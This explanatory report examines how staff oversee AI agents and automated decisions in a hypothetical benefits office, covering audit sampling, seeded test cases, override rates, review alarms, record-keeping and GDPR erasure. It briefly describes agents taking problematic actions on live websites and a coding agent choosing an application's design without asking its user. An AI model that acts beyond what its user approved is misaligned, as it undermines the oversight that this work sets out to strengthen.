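Staff can intervene before an AI agent reaches a final decision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits in advance, planned the task with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Earlier research had mostly described reviewing the result.

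The timing of an intervention seems to affect which requirement people can meet. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they saw. When people worked from a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people's success in stopping visible ones did not improve as much. Intervention also depended on whether people recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement.

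An office that reviews the agent's plan may therefore have fewer errors to catch, but it still can't rely on staff to catch the rest.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe VibeTrace, a tool they built on top of an open-source coding agent to make problems easier to correct once someone has seen them. In an ordinary chat window, a user who dislikes the agent's direction can add another message or start again. VibeTrace draws the run as a branching diagram of actions, with failures in red, and updates it as the agent works. The user can pick any earlier step and give a new instruction there. The agent then continues along a new branch, keeping everything it did before that step.

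One tester asked for a web application that suggests meals. The agent built the whole application and chose the colours and style without asking him. He went back to the step just before building began, keeping the earlier discussion of features, and told the agent to agree the design with him first. VibeTrace then turned his correction into a reusable instruction, and on a later project the agent asked about design before it built anything.

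There is little evidence that this improves intervention. In a test with 20 people, participants using VibeTrace's diagrams answered 95 percent of questions about agent runs correctly, compared with 76 percent using the ordinary log, and took less than half the time. They read the runs but did not try to change them. Eight experienced users tried the whole system and liked it. In a separate benchmark of 20 tasks, each run five times, corrections raised the agent's success rate from 65 to 68 percent. A script made those corrections by sending the same sentence whenever the agent failed.

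In the benefits office, a caseworker could return to the step where the file-preparing agent counted two spellings as two moves, correct it there and keep the rest of the file. This can't undo a letter the agent has already sent, so the office would need to hold any action with outside effects until someone has had a chance to review it. If a caseworker's mistaken correction becomes a reusable instruction, it affects every later file, so the office should require the same approval for these instructions as for a change to the threshold.

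### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making faulty systems acceptable. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, others require an official to keep discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

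People defer to an algorithm's advice when it is wrong, and when they override its advice they often make the decision worse. The London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the actual rate. American judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the recommendations may not help, since some studies found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

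Green then argues that a safeguard that doesn't work is worse than none if people believe in it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green thinks that if the court would have rejected the score without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. Oversight can also shift blame to the caseworker who accepted a faulty output, although she chose neither the model nor the threshold. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise but, when challenged, described it as only a second opinion that staff had to review.

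Defenders can reply that organisations can design, test and improve oversight like any other task. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more defects in the second half of their session. Removing the algorithm also doesn't remove bias, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own caseworkers.

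The reply refutes the claim that people can never oversee an algorithm, but an agency still has much to prove. Most of the tests so far show how oversight fails, and the redesigned screen that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested did not help people catch more wrong answers. Green's own proposal, which is close to what the defenders need, would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before adoption. The remaining disagreement is about an agency that has no such evidence yet. Green would have it do without the algorithm, while a defender might allow a closely measured trial.

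### How many cases someone has to read

An office that wants to know whether faulty decisions are getting through can have someone reread a random sample. If a share p of decisions is faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one faulty decision, the reader needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives:

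n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a fault rate of 1 percent, the formula gives 298.1, so the reader needs 299 cases if she recognises every fault she meets. If she recognises only half, p becomes 0.005 and she needs 598. The last column below is based on twenty minutes per file.

| Fault rate | Cases, if she recognises every fault | Cases, if she recognises half | Hours, if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
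| 10% | 29 | 59 | 20 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 40 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 199 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 1,997 |

If she caught faults at the same rate as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (28 in 71), she would need 759 cases at a fault rate of 1 percent.

The double-counted move is easier to find, because after 1 June it affects 11 of 131 flagged applications a week, or 8.4 percent. A manager who recognises every fault needs to read 35 flagged files for a 95 percent chance of finding one. But one double-counted move looks like a one-off mistake. Finding two might make her suspect the import. For a 95 percent chance of finding two, she needs to read 55 files, which takes about 18 hours.

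By the same arithmetic, if the manager reads 299 files and finds no faults, she can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1 percent, provided she would have recognised any fault. If she recognises only half of them, the rate could be almost 2 percent.

Sampling on this scale is realistic for common faults but not for rare ones, and a single caseworker can't do it from her own files. If she handles 12 flagged applications a week, she needs 25 weeks to see 299, and by then the early decisions may be too old to change.

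### What a low override rate means

The share of recommendations that staff override is easier to measure, because it is already in the log, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose the benefits office's agent also recommends whether to pay or refuse, and caseworkers change 2 percent of its recommendations. The log would show the same 2 percent whether the agent was wrong 2 percent of the time and caseworkers caught every error, or it was wrong 10 percent of the time and they caught one error in five.

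According to Green, some guidance documents suggest that a decision should count as fully automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. An office could pass that test by telling caseworkers to disagree more, which would raise the override rate without improving any decisions.

Seeded test cases can show whether a low override rate reflects an accurate agent or inattentive caseworkers. The office copies closed files for which it knows the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to each copy, and mixes the copies into the ordinary queue. Caseworkers who read carefully will correct most of them. If caseworkers correct only 10 of 50, they catch about 20 percent of errors, so an override rate of 2 percent implies that the agent is wrong in about 10 percent of real cases.

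This estimate is rough. With 50 test cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 percent, which puts the agent's error rate between about 6 and 20 percent. It also assumes that caseworkers never override a correct recommendation. To check that, the office should seed some correct recommendations too. If o is the override rate, d the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers change and f the share of right ones they change, the agent's error rate is:

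p = (o − f) / (d − f)

If caseworkers wrongly change 1 percent of correct recommendations, the agent's error rate falls from 10 percent to about 5.

The planted faults have to resemble real ones, because the catch rate in *Looks Fine to Me* depended heavily on the defect. An office that planted only missing signatures would not learn whether caseworkers catch miscounted moves. The office should also label the copies in the log, where caseworkers can't see the label, so that no letter goes out and no auditor counts the copies as real decisions.

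### From the log to a review and back

These measures are useful only if their results lead to action. Janssen, borrowing from control theory, argues that a legal condition can guide a system only if someone can measure the condition, a record carries the measurement to a decision rule, and the rule leads to an intervention. An annual audit is not enough oversight on its own, because it happens once a year while an agent keeps producing new behaviour.

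The benefits office can connect its log to its impact reviews by deciding in advance which results trigger a review outside the yearly schedule. The thresholds below are invented.

| Signal | What starts a review | What the review might change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for overrides | The same reason five times in a week | The data import, or the facts the model uses |
| Complaints | Two in a month about the same fact | The letter to applicants, or who receives complaints |
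| Random sample | Any fault that could affect other cases | The threshold, or the rule for holding payments |
| Seeded cases | Caseworkers catch fewer than 70 percent | The screen, the guidance or the time allowed for each file |

The first row would have caught the address fault. The overall share of flags that caseworkers cleared rose too little to stand out, but written reasons are a much clearer signal. Suppose caseworkers mention a miscounted move about once in an ordinary week. Five or more mentions in a week would then occur by chance roughly once in five years. With the fault, the average rises to 12 a week, and an alarm set at five would go off in the first full week of affected decisions more than 99 percent of the time. If caseworkers noticed only half of the miscounts, it would still go off within two weeks about 95 percent of the time.

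Because flagged applicants wait about nine days for a decision, the alarm would have come around 17 or 24 June. By then the fault would have affected fewer than 40 people, compared with about 350 if the office had waited for its January review.

After the review, the office could correct the import and change the rule so that two moves recorded within days of each other lead to a phone call instead of a fraud investigation. It could also add the two spellings to the log, which currently contains the count of moves but not the spellings behind it. Software could then look for similar pairs in applications that caseworkers have already refused, and the office could reopen those cases.

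After any of these changes, the manager should keep counting mentions of miscounted moves. If they fall back to about one a week, the correction probably worked. If they stop completely, she should run a few seeded cases to find out whether caseworkers are still checking.

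## How record-keeping affects staff and the people recorded

The alarm for miscounted moves works only if caseworkers type what they actually found. They may write differently once they learn that a manager counts their reasons, times their work and plants errors in their queue. The log also matters to applicants, because it keeps details of their homes and finances long after the office has paid them.

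Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" when an organisation rearranges work in order to record it, and people then adapt to the records. They take the idea from Philip Agre, who in 1993 described "capture" as deliberately reorganising work so that computers could track it in real time.

### Fitting the work to the log

Agre divided capture into five phases. The table applies them to a benefits office that wants its log to show how caseworkers check flagged applications.

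| Phase | What happens | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Someone studies the work and divides it into units that a computer can represent | A project team watches caseworkers and lists four units: open the file, open a document, give a reason, decide |
| Articulation | Someone sets out how the units fit together, in what Agre called a "grammar of action" | Every decision must contain the four units in that order. Phone calls to applicants aren't on the list |
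| Imposition | The organisation gets people to work this way, through rules and machinery | The manual requires the order, and the software blocks any decision without a reason |
| Instrumentation | The organisation starts recording, and people begin to work with the record in mind | The software times each step. Caseworkers open a document because the log will show that they did |
| Elaboration | The organisation analyses the records, combines them with others and adjusts the work again | The manager finds typed reasons slow to sort and replaces them with a menu of eight |

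The menu has no entry for a miscounted move, so caseworkers choose "no fraud found" and the alarm never goes off, though nobody has hidden anything. A caseworker who settles a case by phone also has to open a document she doesn't need, which makes the log inaccurate about how she decided. Agre warned that a grammar of action can oversimplify the work, or describe the official procedure instead of what people do.

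Chappidi and colleagues illustrate the cycle with employers that track attendance by counting how often staff tap their entry cards. Some employees started "coffee badging", or tapping in briefly and leaving. Amazon then redefined an office visit as at least two hours, which an employer can check only if it also records departures.

Organisations often want staff to change how they work in response to being recorded. Some caseworkers who open the tenancy agreement because the log records it will also read it. Accountability capture covers both them and those who open it without reading it, so the concept doesn't predict whether a new log will improve decisions.

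### What 100 practitioners reported

To look for these effects, Chappidi and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They screened 400 professionals with software development experience and invited those who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems, until they had 100 respondents. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

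Automatic recording took place at 87 percent of the respondents' organisations. Of the 100 respondents, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 called the changes positive. Some wrote that colleagues now took documentation more seriously or entered customers' details more carefully. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. A few described colleagues who became depressed or less active, and one wrote of an "Orwellian feeling".

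One respondent described people making "mass changes to information" so that it met their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. The restored entries would match their original hashes, so only an auditor who already held a hash when the audit began could have noticed the change.

Chappidi and colleagues list other ways staff might undermine a record, such as delaying entries, categorising events favourably or avoiding activities that leave a trace. Brandes cites some of these as things respondents described, but the survey paper presents them as possibilities. The paper quotes only one detailed report of falsification, the account of the changed targets, which comes from one anonymous person.

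The survey is reasonable evidence that evasion happens but poor evidence of how often. The respondents were not a random sample of organisations, and they were describing their colleagues' behaviour. People with a software background may also be more likely to build record-keeping systems than to work under them, which could make them more positive about record-keeping. The answers are not entirely consistent either. Only 22 respondents said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, so at least one person reported evasion without counting it as a change in behaviour.

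### Reasons to write less

In the same survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 18 percent were concerned about the potential re-use of data. Chappidi and colleagues accept that close monitoring may be desirable in work such as flying aircraft, but think it puts people in low-paid or insecure jobs particularly at risk.

Suppose the benefits office starts ranking caseworkers by how many files they close. Typing a proper reason takes a minute, so caseworkers may write "documents checked" instead, which takes a couple of seconds. If only a quarter of the notes that would have mentioned a miscounted move still do, the manager sees about 3 mentions a week instead of 12. Her alarm, set at five mentions a week, then goes off in fewer than one week in five. On average she would wait more than five weeks to learn of the fault,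 and by then about 60 affected applicants would have passed through the queue.

Caseworkers also have reason to leave their doubts out of the log. A note such as "I wasn't sure the tenancy agreement was genuine, but I paid because of the backlog" might be the most useful one for a reviewer, but it is also the most likely to harm its author if the payment turns out to be wrong. The caseworker will probably leave it out, or ask a colleague by phone, which the log doesn't record. The manager then sees a series of confident decisions and never learns that caseworkers find tenancy agreements hard to judge.

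Managers and organisations also have reasons to avoid detailed records. Brandes points out that decision records expose the organisation that writes them, and that a more explicit record contains more to check and falsify. A written warning, such as the one Colleen Taylor sent about Robodebt, protects its author but makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance. A manager who wants to be able to claim ignorance can ask staff to raise concerns in person.

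### Limits on keeping everything

An office worried about gaps in its log may decide to record as much as it can. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits this. An organisation may use personal data only for specific purposes (purpose limitation), use no more data than those purposes require (data minimisation), and keep it no longer than they require (storage limitation). These principles protect caseworkers as well as applicants, since a log of how long caseworker 117 spent on each file is data about her.

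Organisations don't always understand these limits. One surveyed practitioner thought that "a lot of GDPR and other regulations require endless retention of business activity records". Other laws may set long retention periods, but the GDPR's storage limitation principle requires nearly the opposite.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) considers the AI Act's record-keeping duties alongside the GDPR and concludes that organisations should keep only necessary records. This is sound, but it is hard to know in advance which records will be necessary, as the benefits office found with the source of its address counts.

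Keeping too little information also causes problems. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force that used face recognition and deleted the images of people it had not recognised. Deleting the images protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Being able to assess fairness is also a reason for the benefits office to keep entries for the applications it pays automatically.

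### An applicant asks for erasure

In September 2026, the woman whose move the import counted twice asks the office to erase everything it holds about her. The internal auditor, who is due in January, will need to reconstruct the decision.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on six grounds, including that the organisation no longer needs the data or has processed them unlawfully. It also contains five exceptions. Under two of these, a public office could argue that it needs the data to exercise its official authority, or to establish or defend legal claims.

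Without the count of her moves, nobody could show why the office held her money for nine days. She can reply that the count was false and that the office has paid her, but she might need the count as evidence if she later asked for compensation.

For the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 of Europe's data protection authorities examined how organisations handle requests to erase personal data, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Some organisations applied exceptions to the right to erasure automatically, without considering the individual case, and a few authorities found organisations that didn't document why they had refused. Malta's authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quotation. No exception applied, because no law required the insurer to keep the data.

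The exceptions apply only "to the extent that processing is necessary", so the office should go through her file item by item. It has a good case for keeping the twelve values, the score, the threshold, the model version and the caseworker's reason until the audit is over and the time for a challenge has passed. The case is weaker for bank statements that nobody used, or a full copy of her documents in an agent's trace. Her current file should show one move, but the log has to keep the original figure of two because the model received that figure.

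The office has a month to answer, or up to three if it tells her it needs longer. If it refuses any part of the request, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to the authority or go to court.

### Four partial solutions

Pseudonyms would let more people use the log without learning whose file they were reading. An office could replace each person's name and case number with a code, and store the list linking codes to people separately. A manager looking for common faults rarely needs the names. But data remain personal if the organisation or someone else can link them back to an individual, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) found that some organisations had responded to erasure requests by pseudonymising or partly masking the data, which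 does not count as deletion.

Even destroying the list might not make the data anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft published for comment, sets out three tests. According to the summary in Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026), data pass if nobody can isolate a unique combination of values that belongs to one person, link that person's record to another dataset, or infer anything specific from the data. Data that fail a test need further assessment. Twelve facts about a benefits applicant could easily be a unique combination, and someone with access to the housing register might find a match.

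Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026) explains that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, even though it remains personal for whoever has the key. The office might therefore be able to give coded entries to an outside researcher as anonymous data, but the applicant would still have rights over the office's own copy.

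If her data are stored separately, fewer people can see them. The EDPB recommends restricting the use of data, or keeping them separate, when an organisation lawfully refuses to erase them. The office could move her entries to a store that only the auditor can open, although the data would still exist and could still leak. The office would also need a quick way to reopen the entries if she appealed, or they would arrive too late to be useful.

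Back-ups complicate deletion. If an organisation restores a system from an old copy, erased data will reappear unless the organisation has kept a list of erasure requests and applies them again. That list is itself a record of the people who asked to be forgotten. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) reports that Belgian regulators reprimanded one organisation in 2022 for logging too much information about such requests.

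Hashes let the office keep the twelve values out of the log, as in the BankGPT example, and store them in a database where they can be deleted. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) acknowledges that once the original data are gone, an auditor can check whether inputs are consistent but can't reconstruct the substance of the decision.

A hash may also reveal more than the office intends. If the log contained a separate hash for the address count, anyone could hash every count from 0 to 20 and see which result matched. The office can prevent this by combining the value with a long, secret random number before hashing it.

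A related method is to encrypt each applicant's data with her own key and destroy the key when she asks for erasure. The unreadable text stays in the log, so the hash chain remains intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting an individual key achieves nothing if the software can derive it again from a master key. If one master key covered a whole day, destroying it would make every other applicant's entries from that day unreadable too, unless the office had re-encrypted them first. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim the method satisfies the GDPR, partly because the details around the encrypted text may still identify someone.

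None of these methods lets the office reconstruct the decision after erasing the twelve values, but the office can use a retention schedule to decide when to erase them. For example, it might delete an agent's search results after three months and the values and reasons after two years, and keep only monthly totals after that. The EDPB found one organisation that applied its longest retention period to everything. It praised others that used a "data deletion matrix", which lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period.

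With a deletion schedule, the office could tell the woman the date by which her entries will be deleted. But any date may turn out to be too early. The Horizon inquiry could not check part of Lee Castleton's figures because Fujitsu's archive no longer went back far enough.

### Protecting the people in the log

The office could bar managers from using the log to appraise staff. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies restricting the use of employee records for surveillance. This rule also fits the principle of purpose limitation if the office told staff the log was for checking decisions.

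Appraising individual caseworkers from the log would often be unfair. If ten caseworkers share 50 cases seeded with errors, each gets five. A caseworker who catches 70 percent of errors in the long run will catch two or fewer of her five about one time in six. Five cases are too few to judge her by, although the team's total is still useful.

A complete ban would go too far, because the log might show that someone had refused thirty applications without opening a file. The office could allow an exception for suspected serious misconduct, and someone outside the caseworker's line of management could decide when it applies. Staff would have little reason to trust the ban if their own manager could use the exception.

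The office can also control who reads the log and record each time they do. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for complying with the AI Act, asks whether an organisation has defined who may read, query or export logs. A record of searches could show that a manager had looked up every entry by caseworker 117 in the week before her appraisal. But it would help only if someone other than the manager checked it, and it would be another log about staff.

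Brandes recommends checking records against others that the decision-maker did not write. This makes falsification easier to detect, but it does not remove the reasons for falsifying records. Of the remedies, it has the most evidence, but that evidence comes from Dai and colleagues' experiments with agents' logs, not from employees worried about their jobs.

Chappidi and colleagues did not test their suggestions, and there seems to be no published trial of whether banning the use of the log in appraisals, or recording who reads it, makes staff write more honestly. The benefits office could run a three-month trial in which one team works under a written promise that nobody will use the log to appraise them, and another works under the existing rules. The office would plant the same faults in both teams' queues and count how often the reason staff typed named the fault. It would need to exclude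 any manager who had already quoted the log in an appraisal, because her team would be unlikely to believe the promise.
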